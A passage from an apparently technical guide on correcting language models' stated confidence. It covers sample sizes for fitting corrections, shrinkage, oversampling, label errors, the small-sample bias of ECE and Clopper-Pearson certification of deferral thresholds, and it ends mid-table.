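With only the first group, the algorithm corrects A and B but cannot change C, and the Brier score is 0.133. When a group of all questions is added, the most valuable first patch covers A and C, which both start at 20% and are right 80% of the time on average. This patch raises them to 80%, the same confidence as B. The remaining errors partly cancel and fall below the example's limit of 0.2, so the algorithm stops with a worse Brier score of 0.320. A stricter limit would not fully fix this, because A and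 B now have the same confidence and belong to the same groups, so no later patch can separate them.

Noise is a more common reason for a group's correction to do harm. Even when a group needs no correction, its observed accuracy will differ from its confidence by chance. Patching it then adds about p(1 − p)/N to the Brier score on new questions, where p is the group's accuracy and N is the size of the whole calibration set. The group's size doesn't affect this increase, because a smaller group has a larger random error but contains fewer answers. With 400 labelled answers and an accuracy of 60%, each needless patch adds about 0.0006, and 50 of them add 0.03. The actual increase is larger, because the algorithm picks the groups with the largest gaps.

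Groups also have to suit the task. When Fedorova and colleagues applied their ten questions to a different task, predicting whether a reply was unsafe, the overall Brier score barely changed, from 0.107 with topics alone to 0.106. After they added five questions about safety, such as whether the reasoning describes a concrete way the reply could cause harm, the score fell to 0.102. But the calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106.

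### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One known regime, good calibration elsewhere | Discount | 1 |
| One known regime, poor calibration elsewhere | Platt scaling with a shift for the regime | 3 |
| Several overlapping regimes (k of them) | Platt scaling with a shift for each regime | k + 2 |
| Many separate topics | Partly pooled curves | 2 common, plus 2 per topic |
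| Many overlapping groups | Patching with safeguards | 1 or 2 per patch |

For one known kind of question, a slope term is worth adding only if the calibration answers of that kind cover several levels of confidence. Choosing between a discount and a shift requires the same spread. For sycophancy, whoever fits the correction should first ask the model the same questions with and without a suggestion. If accuracy and confidence hardly change, as one might expect from a model that resists false claims as well as GPT-5 did, the sycophancy indicator is unnecessary. Otherwise, the calibration set should contain right and wrong suggestions in about the same proportion as real users make them.

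When several regimes overlap, a single regression should estimate all the shifts. Adding an indicator for questions that belong to two regimes makes sense if accuracy on them clearly differs from what the two shifts predict and the calibration set contains enough of them to measure the difference.

With many topics, plain Platt scaling is the baseline, and a more complex method should replace it only if it lowers the Brier score on separate questions. Partial pooling suits topics of unequal size because it limits the damage from those with few labelled answers. Patching is an option for users with thousands of labelled answers. If they can also read the model's reasoning, grouping by the doubts and checks it contains is a better first choice than grouping by topic, given the results on three of the four benchmarks.

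## Estimating the risk from a few dozen labelled questions

The discount and the shift both depend on a model's accuracy inside a regime, which the user has to estimate from labelled questions. A newly discovered regime may have only 20 of these. The user can work out with simple arithmetic how far off the estimate may be and whether a correction based on it is likely to help.

### How uncertain a risk parameter is

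Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 20 regime questions and gets eight wrong. Its accuracy is 60%, so ρ is 1 − 0.60/0.90 = 0.33. But the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 19% to 64%. If the true rate were 19%, eight or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, as would eight or fewer if it were 64%. The right confidence for an answer stated at 90% could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

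| Regime questions | Errors | 95% interval for the error rate | What a stated 90% could deserve | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 19% to 64% | 36% to 81% | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| 50 | 20 | 26% to 55% | 45% to 74% | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| 200 | 80 | 33% to 47% | 53% to 67% | 0.26 to 0.41 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many questions. How narrow it has to be depends on the decision. With a deferral threshold of 75%, 20 questions are too few to decide whether these answers should go to a human, but 50 are enough in this example because the whole interval then lies below the threshold.

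A sample without errors is also weak evidence. If the error rate is e, the chance of 20 right answers in a row is (1 − e)²⁰, which falls to 5% when e is 14%. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound, so the model may still be wrong on one question in seven. For larger samples the bound is close to 3/n, which means that it takes about 60 questions without an error to get below 5% and about 300 to get below 1%. (Bounds of this kind can also be used to certify an error rate.)

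### When a correction does more harm than good

Suppose that a model always states c inside a regime and is right with probability p. The true gap is δ = c − p, and without a correction the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + δ². If the user replaces c with the accuracy observed on n questions, the gap disappears, but the sampling error of that accuracy takes its place. Its mean square is p(1 − p)/n. The correction therefore lowers the Brier score on average only if

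n > p(1 − p) / δ²

| True gap | Break-even at 60% accuracy | Break-even at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 24 questions | 9 questions |
| 5 points | 96 questions | 36 questions |
| 2 points | 600 questions | 225 questions |

A few dozen labelled questions are enough to correct a gap of 10 points or more, but a gap of 2 points is better left uncorrected. Even at the break-even size, whether the correction helps depends on which questions are sampled. For example, with an accuracy of 60%, a true gap of 10 points and 24 questions, the corrected confidence is closer to the truth than the stated confidence in about 60% of samples, equally far off in 10% and further off in 30%.

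A partial correction is safer. The best share of the observed gap to remove is

w = δ² / (δ² + p(1 − p)/n)

At break-even, w is one half. In the same example, full correction and no correction each add 0.010 to the lowest possible Brier score, while removing half the observed gap adds 0.005.

The true gap δ is unknown, and the observed gap tends to be larger. On average, the square of the observed gap exceeds δ² by p(1 − p)/n, so one can estimate δ² by subtracting that amount. For example, if a model states 90% confidence but gets eight of 20 questions wrong, the observed gap is 30 points and the estimate of δ² is 0.090 − 0.012 = 0.078. The share w of the observed gap to correct is then 0.078/0.090 = 0.87, which lowers the stated 90% to 64% instead of 60%. By the same reasoning, a full correction is worthwhile only if the observed gap exceeds about 1.4 standard errors. For 20 questions at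 an accuracy near 60%, the gap must be at least 15 points.

### Pulling the estimate towards a pooled rate

The shrinkage above pulls the estimate towards no correction. If the user has already measured other regimes of the same model, their average is usually a better target. Suppose that the average error rate in those regimes was 20%, and that the true rates typically differed from it by about 9 percentage points. A beta distribution with parameters 4 and 16 describes this spread. Using it as a prior has the same effect as adding 20 imaginary questions with four errors to the sample:

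estimated error rate = (errors + 4) / (questions + 20)

| Errors observed | Raw error rate | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 10% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 30% |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 34% |
| 80 of 200 | 40% | 38% |

With eight errors in 20 labelled questions, the prior raises the corrected confidence from 60% to 70% and lowers ρ from 0.33 to 0.22. The 95% interval for the error rate becomes 17% to 45%.

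*PEBS* (2026), which calibrates scores for individual human raters, gives the general formula for this kind of partial pooling:

estimate = ω · local + (1 − ω) · pooled, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between groups and V is the sampling variance of the local estimate. In the example the two are equal, so ω is one half and the result lies midway between 40% and 20%. If the model's stated confidence differs between regimes, the formula should use ρ instead of the error rate. The sampling variance of ρ is about p(1 − p)/n divided by the square of the mean stated confidence.

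The weak point is τ, which is hard to estimate from three or four regimes. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the prior's average and strength as unknown and uses a set of priors instead of one. A simpler check is to try several strengths. The estimate is 33% with 10 imaginary questions instead of 20, and 27% with 40. This range is much narrower than the sampling interval, so the prior's exact strength is not the main source of uncertainty.

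Shrinkage helps only if the new regime resembles the old ones. If its true error rate is 30%, the prior reduces the typical error of the estimate from 10 percentage points to 7. If the true rate is 40%, the typical error is about 11 points with or without the prior. The pooled rate should come from other regimes, not from all questions. Researchers single out a regime because the model does badly on it, so pulling its estimated error rate towards that of ordinary questions would make the correction too weak.

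### Fitting fewer numbers

A small sample supports only a simple correction. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared several recalibration maps on Laya, a small model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They divided 1,065 synthetic questions into four groups by type and number of options. Laya was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five.

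A separate temperature for each group lowered the average ECE within groups from 0.143 to 0.073, and 10 labelled questions per group were enough to reach 0.089. Platt scaling needed about 20 questions per group to do about as well. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin, needed about 40, and isotonic regression needed about 80. With larger samples, Platt scaling did best. The test questions came from the same generator as the calibration questions, which helps every method. When the researchers held out one of their seven question sets at a time, the error with separate temperatures rose to 0.099.

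Using one temperature for all the groups raised Laya's overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, because the groups needed opposite corrections. Shen also proved that a temperature cannot lower confidence past one half. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) tested the maps on the stated confidence of two small open models, using half of the questions for fitting and half for testing.

| Model and question set | Before | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
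|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, obscure facts (PopQA) | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, search questions (NQ-Open) | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, exam questions (MMLU) | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, had a lower ECE than both more flexible maps in all three tests. In the third test, histogram binning gave a worse result than no correction. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) advises against histogram binning and isotonic regression on typical software engineering benchmarks, because they fit too many numbers for so few examples.

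For 20 questions from one regime, this favours a single discount or shift.

Small groups also make it hard to tell which map is better. Khan and Misri simulated a perfectly calibrated model to see how high its ECE could rise by chance. The highest 5% of simulated ECEs were above about 0.20 in a group of 25 questions and above about 0.05 in a group of 681.

### Why random samples contain too few errors

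A random sample of an accurate model's answers consists mostly of right answers given with high confidence, which contain little information about how often such answers are wrong. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect on three sets of mathematical word problems, using confidence computed from token probabilities, which was close to 100% on most answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, 50 calibration examples improved the confidence estimates substantially on all three sets, but a stable improvement took fewer examples on the hardest set, GSMHard, than on GSM8K and SVAMP.

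The break-even formula gives the same order. The table shows its results for the accuracy and ECE that Ma and colleagues measured before any correction, using ECE as the gap.

| Model and question set | Accuracy | Gap | Break-even | Errors expected in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 62 points | 1 question | 32 or 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 17 points | 6 questions | 9 |
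| Qwen3 8B with reasoning, GSMHard | 81.0% | 19 points | 5 questions | 9 or 10 |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning, GSM8K | 95.8% | 4 points | 23 questions | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning, SVAMP | 97.2% | 3 points | 35 questions | 1 or 2 |

If a model always gives a confidence near 100%, the gap is 1 − p and the break-even size becomes p/(1 − p). A sample of that size contains p errors on average, or just under one, so a correction starts to help at about the size where the user can expect to see one error. At an accuracy of 99%, that is about 100 questions.

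Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to hard sets exposing confident errors more often. They are right, but accuracy is no harder to measure on the easy sets. With 50 questions, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points for Qwen3 on GSM8K and 6.7 points for Llama on GSMHard. The easy set is difficult because the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is only 4 points, not much more than the standard error. There is also a 12% chance that Qwen3 makes no errors on the 50 questions, in which case the fitted map would leave its confidence near 100%.

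A regime can also be rare. If 5% of real questions belong to it, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten, and collecting 50 would take about 1,000 labels.

### Sampling more from the regime

The remedy is to label more questions from the regime than its real share and then correct for this with weights:

1. Divide unlabelled questions into groups by something that is known before grading, such as a regime flag or the stated confidence.
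2. Record each group's share of real questions. This requires no labels.
3. Label a fixed number from each group, chosen at random within it.
4. Give each labelled question a weight equal to its group's real share divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose a detector flags 10% of questions, and the model is right on 60% of the flagged questions and 90% of the others. The user can get 200 labels.

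| Group | Real share | Random sample | Oversampled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10% | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Not flagged | 90% | 180 | 100 | 1.8 |

Oversampling flagged questions reduces the standard error of accuracy on them from 11 percentage points to 5. The standard error on the other questions rises only slightly, from 2.2 to 3.0 points.

The user can ignore the weights when estimating ρ inside each group, but needs them to estimate anything the groups share, such as overall accuracy or a common Platt slope. The unweighted accuracy in the oversampled set is 75%, but the model is right on 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90% = 87% of real questions. A single map fitted without weights would therefore make the average confidence 12 points too low.

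Oversampling by stated confidence works the same way, and it helps with models that state the same figure for most questions. The user can see the stated confidence before grading any answers, so they can choose equal numbers of questions from each confidence level.

Ma and colleagues suggest sampling more of the wrong answers. But finding them requires grading, and once an answer has been labelled there is no reason to leave it out. A more useful version is to oversample answers that are likely to be wrong, such as those a second model disagrees with, and weight them as above.

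Some existing datasets contain a disproportionate number of errors. A logistic correction can allow for this by adding ln r to the fitted constant, where r is how many times as likely wrong answers were as right ones to enter the sample. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time but half the answers in its calibration set are wrong, r is 9, and adding ln 9 turns a fitted 50% back into 90%.

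### How many questions the experiments needed

Published results on the necessary sample size range from about 10 to several hundred questions. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how large the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was and how many parameters the researchers fitted.

In *BAS* (2026), which scores confidence by the decisions it leads to, isotonic regression came close to its best result with 50 to 100 calibration examples and did clearly worse with 25 or fewer. This agrees with the 80 per group in Khan and Misri's tests. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tried to remove 12 open models' preference for particular answer options, such as "No" over "Yes". They drew 100 random calibration sets of each size from 20 to 1,000 questions, and 100 questions were generally enough for a stable effect. Their correction needs only one average score for each option.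 They balanced every calibration set so that each option was correct equally often, a form of stratified sampling.

Methods that read a model's internal state need more labelled questions. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained predictors of correctness on five open models' internal states, compressed to 128 numbers. The table gives the average ECE over the five models.

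| Predictor | 25 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the state before the answer | 0.303 | 0.225 |
| Reads the state before the answer, imitates a teacher | 0.265 | 0.186 |
| Reads the state after the answer | 0.245 | 0.167 |

The gains continued up to 300 to 400 examples. The predictor that imitates a teacher is much less label-efficient than its results with 25 examples make it look, because its teacher had learned from about 1,000 labelled answers. Kale also balanced the question sets so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%. A random sample of 25 answers from an accurate model would contain fewer errors, so the predictors would probably do worse.

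*TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fits a logistic regression to several measures of how a model's uncertainty changes as it writes. With 5% of the questions used for calibration, the method had about the same Brier score as the best competing method, but its AUROC was less stable. With 20% or more, it did better on both.

One of their sets has too few right answers instead. Qwen2.5 7B answered only 86 of its 817 questions about misconceptions correctly, so 5% of the set would contain about four right answers. Always stating a confidence of 10.5%, the average accuracy, gives a Brier score of 0.094. The best of the 21 methods compared reached 0.091, even with more than 280 questions for calibration. In such a case, one fixed confidence for the whole regime is almost as good as any of these methods.

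The smallest sample comes from another study of Laya. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained the model on between 143 and 2,818 labelled examples. The training program sets aside a tenth of the examples and uses them to fit a temperature for each of three question types. With 143 examples, it sets aside 14, an average of fewer than five per type. The model's ECE was still 0.067, about the same as the 0.070 after training on the full set.

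This is poor evidence that 14 questions are enough. Each of the two smallest sample sizes had only one training run, and ECE did not fall steadily as the sample grew. It was 0.096 with twice as many examples and 0.041 with four times as many. When the researchers trained for 54 passes over the same 143 examples instead of four passes, ECE rose to 0.206, with the program again fitting the temperatures on only 14 examples. ECE was probably low in the first run more because the model was already close to calibrated than because of the fit.

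About 20 to 50 questions from a regime are a reasonable start for fitting a single number when the gap in that regime is 20 points or more. A gap of 5 points requires 100 or more questions when accuracy is moderate, and a flexible curve requires at least 50 to 100 for each group that has its own curve.

### A calibration set without the failing kind of question

A larger sample does not help if it leaves out the questions on which the model fails. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes such a case with an agent that answers business questions by writing database queries. Some questions have no correct query, either because the database lacks the data or because a term such as "revenue" has two definitions. The agent should then decline or ask what the user means.

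Lee first computed confidence by applying hand-set weights to what the program observed while running a query. This rule gave most answers to the development questions the same score, because every answer had already passed a series of automatic checks. The rule seemed useless for ranking, so Lee replaced it with a logistic regression on four features: the number of table joins, the length of the query, the number of repair attempts and the number of problems found. The regression lowered confidence for long queries with many joins, which had caused most of the errors in development.

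On the 80 test questions the agent returned 37 answers, and Lee scored both versions on them.

| Measure (lower is better) | Hand-set rule | Fitted regression |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.189 | 0.337 |
| Brier score | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Average error rate among accepted answers | 0.164 | 0.436 |

The last row shows the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible number of accepted answers, when the most confident are accepted first. Accepting answers in random order would give about 0.35, so the regression ranked them worse than chance.

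Lee traces the failure to the development data, which contained only answers to answerable questions. The regression therefore could not learn to assign low confidence when the agent answered a question it should have declined. On the test, all 24 answers to answerable questions were right, including those with complex queries. All 13 errors were answers to unanswerable or ambiguous questions. If these questions tended to produce short, simple queries, the regression would have given the wrong answers the highest confidence.

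Lee discarded the better score because of the same gap in the data. The hand-set rule could not rank the development answers, but it ranked the test answers well. But neither version was well calibrated. Stating the average accuracy of 65% for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.228, better than both.

With only 37 answers, an ECE of 0.189 could occur by chance even if calibration were perfect. The test questions also came from only ten templates, so they are not independent. Lee found that the agent was 24 percentage points ahead of a larger model, with an interval of 11 to 38 points when each question was counted separately. Resampling whole templates widened the interval to between −13 and 56 points. For the same reason, 20 regime questions written from two templates contain much less information than 20 unrelated ones.

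A few labels would have been enough to avoid the failure. Every answer to the unanswerable and ambiguous questions was wrong, and five wrong answers in a row are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that accuracy is below 45%. But the calibration set has to include such questions, and the correction needs a feature that identifies them.

### Wrong and disputed labels

Errors in the labels distort the estimate in a way that more questions cannot fix. If a share ε of the right-or-wrong labels is flipped at random, the measured accuracy is

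p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

If a model's true accuracy is 90% but 10% of the labels are flipped, it seems to be right only 82% of the time. A model that states 90% confidence is then perfectly calibrated, but the user would measure a ρ of 0.09 and lower its confidence by 8 points. With more than about 23 questions, this bias is larger than the standard error, and checking the existing labels helps more than collecting new ones. At a true accuracy of 60% the bias is only 2 points, so label errors distort the estimate most when the model is accurate. If the fraction of flipped labels, ε, is known, one can recover the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

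When Khan and Misri replaced some of Laya's training labels with random wrong ones, the model went from overconfident to underconfident. They measured accuracy on clean test labels, but fitted the temperatures on examples with the same share of wrong labels as the rest of the training data.

| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 0.070 |
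| 10% | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 0.064 |
| 20% | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 0.131 |
| 40% | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 0.244 |

Relative to accuracy, confidence fell by 11, 19 and 31 points, which is close to what the wrong labels alone would cause. A wrong label almost always makes a right answer look wrong, so the three shares of wrong labels would lower measured accuracy by about 9, 17 and 31 points. The experiment cannot separate the effect on the temperatures from the effect on the rest of the training, and each noisy result comes from one run. At 10%, ECE stayed about the same even though the error had changed direction.

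Real label errors are spread unevenly. In the same study, a second model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. Judged by the original labels, Laya answered 40% of these questions wrong, compared with 12% of the others. Lee later relabelled 50 tasks without looking at the first labels and changed four, all of them among the 15 ambiguous tasks. A regime of difficult or ambiguous questions is therefore likely to have more wrong labels than average, which inflates its ρ.

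*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) measured how much apparent overconfidence comes from disputed questions. Three small models stated their confidence when judging whether students had shown that they understood a mathematical idea. Three experts had labelled each of the 2,100 decisions, and the majority view counted as correct. The experts were unanimous on 1,887 and split two to one on 213.

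| Model | ECE, unanimous | ECE, split | AUROC, unanimous | AUROC, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.051 | 0.209 | 0.876 | 0.620 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.066 | 0.374 | 0.720 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.778 | 0.595 |

When the three experts split two to one, Flash-Lite's stated confidence averaged 98%, and its answers matched the majority about 61% of the time. The experts' own answers matched the majority only two thirds of the time. Some of the 37-point gap therefore reflects uncertainty about which answer is right, but 98% is still too confident for such questions.

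Dropping disputed questions from the calibration set would hide this problem, because the remaining questions would be easier than the real ones. It is better to keep them and record the outcome as the share of experts who agree with the model's answer, so that it is 0.67 or 0.33 instead of 1 or 0. The corrected confidence then estimates how likely a randomly chosen expert is to agree with the answer, and it should never be above 67% on a split decision. If there are enough disputed questions and a program can recognise them in advance, they can also be treated as a separate regime.

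## Checking the correction and certifying an error rate

A correction nearly always looks good on the questions used to fit it. Before relying on it, a user should test it on new questions, look at each regime separately, compare it with a single fixed confidence, and work out how much of the improvement could be chance. These checks show whether the corrected confidence is about right, but limiting how often accepted answers will be wrong takes a stricter method and usually more labels.

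### Fresh questions, one regime at a time

The test questions must not have been used in any earlier step. If a user tries five correction maps on them and keeps the best, they have become calibration questions. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of reuse with an image classifier that had learned its training images almost perfectly. The classifier's measured calibration error fell as the test set included more of those images, and was close to zero when the test set contained only training images.

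When labels are scarce, *cross-validation* lets the user test on every labelled question. The user divides the questions into five parts, fits the map on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. The final map is fitted on all the questions, so it should do slightly better than the five test versions.

Results inside a regime matter more than overall results, which dilute the correction's effect. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on questions in the regime but gets 65% of them right, and the correction lowers its confidence to 60%. The Brier score inside the regime falls from 0.290 to 0.230. If the regime makes up 10% of all questions, the overall score falls by only 0.006, which is easy to miss. Sampling the regime separately is therefore better, as it is for the calibration set.

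### Comparing with a fixed confidence

A lower Brier score does not prove that the corrected figures contain any information about individual answers. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested four open code-writing models on MBPP+, which contains short Python exercises, and BigCodeBench, which contains harder tasks that use software libraries. A program counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests. One of their confidence scores was the average probability of the program's tokens. They fitted Platt scaling with five-fold cross-validation.

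| Model and benchmark | Programs correct | Brier before | Brier after | Always stating the average accuracy | Skill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 46.0% | 0.459 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP+ | 66.1% | 0.300 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.001 |
| QwenCoder, MBPP+ | 65.9% | 0.273 | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.010 |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 6.5% | 0.856 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.001 |
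| DeepSeek-Coder, BigCodeBench | 20.6% | 0.659 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.000 |
| QwenCoder, BigCodeBench | 8.2% | 0.781 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.003 |

CodeLlama's Brier score on the harder benchmark fell by 93%, but stating 6.5% confidence every time, the share of its programs that work, would have matched that result. Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried three other confidence scores and isotonic regression, and the highest skill score they found was 0.041.

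The correction is still useful because it shows that nobody should run CodeLlama's programs for such tasks unchecked, but it cannot pick out the few that work. Token probabilities measure how predictable a program's text is, while correctness depends on what the program does when it runs. In one example, a program that compared only neighbouring elements of a list, instead of all pairs, received about the same confidence as a correct one.

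A user should make the same comparison within each regime. In the earlier example with reading questions and logic puzzles, corrected confidences of 96% and 64% give a skill score of 0.16 overall but zero within each kind of question.

### How much could be chance

The *bootstrap* estimates how much a result depends on which questions happened to be in the test set. It draws a new set of the same size from the test questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result, typically 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these results form an interval. A comparison of corrected and uncorrected confidence has to use the same questions for both in each draw, as Kong, Wang and colleagues did in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026).

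Suppose a model always states 90% in some regime, and the correction lowers this to 65%. The correction raises the squared error of each right answer by 0.1125 and lowers that of each wrong answer by 0.3875, so it helps whenever accuracy is below 77.5%. If 60% of the test answers are right, the average improvement is 0.088. The interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.19 with 20 test questions and from about 0.02 to 0.16 with 50, so 50 questions are enough to show that this correction helps, but 20 are not.

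The interval treats the fitted map as fixed, so it does not reflect how much the map would change with another calibration set. If the questions come from a few templates, each draw should take whole templates rather than individual questions, as Lee did.

When a user checks many regimes, some intervals will exclude zero by chance. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports how ECE changed when small models' weights were stored at lower precision. The 95% interval excluded zero in 11 of 80 comparisons, but about four would have excluded it by chance. With ten independent regimes, the chance of at least one false finding of this kind is 40%.

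### ECE on small samples

ECE is a poor measure for a small test set, because it is above zero even when calibration is perfect. Suppose that a model states figures close to 80% on 200 questions and is perfectly calibrated. The user sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into ten bins of 20. Each bin should contain 16 right answers, but many will contain 14 or 18. ECE counts each deviation as an error in either direction, and the average deviation is about

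√(2/π) · √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.80 × 0.089 = 0.07

where p is the accuracy and n the number of answers in a bin. A perfectly calibrated model therefore has an ECE near 0.07 on this test. With 100 answers in each bin the figure would be 0.03, and with 500 it would be 0.014.

Subtracting 0.07 from the measured ECE is not enough to correct it. If every answer were overconfident by 5 points, ECE would average 0.084, only 0.014 more than with perfect calibration, and it typically varies by 0.017 from one sample to the next. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) shows in simulations that the bias grows as calibration improves, so ECE is least reliable for judging a correction that works. The difference between average confidence and accuracy is more sensitive here, with a standard error of about 3 points on 200 answers, but overconfidence on some answers can cancel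 underconfidence on others.

The bias also depends on how many bins the answers fill. Isotonic regression merges confidence values, so its output might fill two bins where Platt scaling fills ten. With 100 answers in each of the two bins, perfect calibration would give an ECE of 0.03 instead of 0.07, so isotonic regression would look better even if it were no better calibrated.

Sun and colleagues tested the stated confidence of four open models on 100 exam questions about business ethics. With 20 bins, the ECE was 0.139 for Llama 3 8B, 0.090 for Qwen3 8B and 0.072 for Qwen3 14B. These figures look like clear miscalibration, but Sun and colleagues found none of the three significantly miscalibrated by their own method. It squares the gap in each bin and subtracts the part that chance would produce:

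corrected squared gap = gap² − s²/n

Here s² is the variance of outcome minus confidence within the bin. If 14 of 20 answers given at 80% confidence are right, the squared gap is 0.010 and the part expected from chance is 0.011, so the bin contains no evidence of miscalibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) had already found that a debiased estimate of this kind was closer to the true error than the usual estimate.

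A bootstrap interval does not solve the problem, because each redrawn set keeps the sampling error of the test set and adds more of its own. In the example with 200 answers, the redrawn sets would have an average ECE of about 0.10, and the interval would exclude the true value of zero. In simulations with 100 answers, Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less often than intended when the true error was small.

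As an alternative, *V-ECE* (2026) describes fitting a second correction on separate data and measuring how much it helps on the test answers. If the first correction worked, the second should not help. A badly fitted second correction makes this estimate of the remaining calibration error too low, while noise makes ordinary ECE too high, so the true value is probably between the two.

ECE can also be low when very confident errors are far too common. If a model states 99% on 200 questions and gets six wrong, ECE is only 0.02, but a calibrated model would have made about two errors. *Beyond ECE* proposes a ratio that exposes this:

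ratio = (1/N) · Σ 1/(1 − c_i), summed over the wrong answers

The ratio's expected value is 1 under perfect calibration, and in this case it is 3. The paper reports the ratio for ordinary classifiers on 15 datasets. It was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets without correction, on ten after isotonic regression and on none after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression can output a confidence of exactly 100%, and a single error at that confidence makes the ratio enormous.

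### Telling two models apart

Kong and colleagues measured how many labelled questions it takes to tell which of two models is better calibrated. They compared the base versions of three open models with the versions trained to follow instructions, which were less well calibrated. They took the probability of the model's chosen option letter as its confidence. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 random sets of questions and looked for the smallest size at which the base version had the lower ECE in at least 97.5% of the sets.

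| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Redux (a corrected version) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 110 | 159 | 197 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 49 | 78 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 75 | 126 | 750 |

Fewer than 200 labels were enough in eight of the nine cases. These sizes make it likely that the better model comes out ahead, but they are too small for a confidence interval that reliably excludes zero. With that many labels, the average difference is about two standard errors, so a user's own 95% interval would include zero about half the time. Excluding zero four times out of five takes roughly twice as many labels. Comparing two corrections for the same model may take still more, because the difference between them is often small.

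### The Clopper-Pearson bound

A user who accepts answers above a deferral threshold may want a guarantee, for example that at most 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, with 95% confidence. The *Clopper-Pearson bound* can provide it. Suppose that n calibration answers lie above the threshold and that k of them are wrong. The bound U is the error rate at which so few errors would occur only 5% of the time:

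P(k or fewer errors in n answers, if the error rate is U) = 0.05

The threshold passes if U is at most 10%. When the sample has no errors, U is the earlier bound, given by (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05. Since 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, the user needs at least 29 accepted answers to pass with no errors.

This calculation is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. A user who tries 20 thresholds and picks one that passes has had 20 chances to pass by luck. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 20, so each threshold must pass at 0.25%.

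| Errors among the accepted answers | Answers needed, one threshold | Answers needed, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 57 |
| 1 | 46 | 79 |
| 2 | 61 | 98 |

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) follows this procedure with thresholds fixed in advance, and returns no threshold if none passes. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) tests many thresholds using the bound for a single threshold, so it claims no guarantee.

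Testing the thresholds in a fixed order lets each test use the full error allowance instead of a share of it. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts with the highest threshold, lowers it step by step and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, and the chance of that is within the allowance. With 200 accepted answers and a 10% limit on the error rate, the Clopper-Pearson bound permits 12 errors instead of 8.

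The drawback is that the highest thresholds accept few answers. If only 15 answers lie above the first threshold, that threshold fails the test even if all 15 are correct, and the search ends. Starting at a threshold that accepts at least 29 answers, and preferably more, avoids this. The user can count the accepted answers without looking at their labels, so choosing the starting threshold this way does not affect the guarantee.

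### What 200 questions could certify

Shen applied the bound to the eleven small models, with 200 calibration questions for each of the two tasks, and divided the 5% among all the thresholds. With a limit of 20%, three of the 22 combinations of model and task had a certified threshold.

| Model and task | Accuracy | AUROC | Share accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, science | 91.8% | 0.655 | 99.8% | 8.1% |
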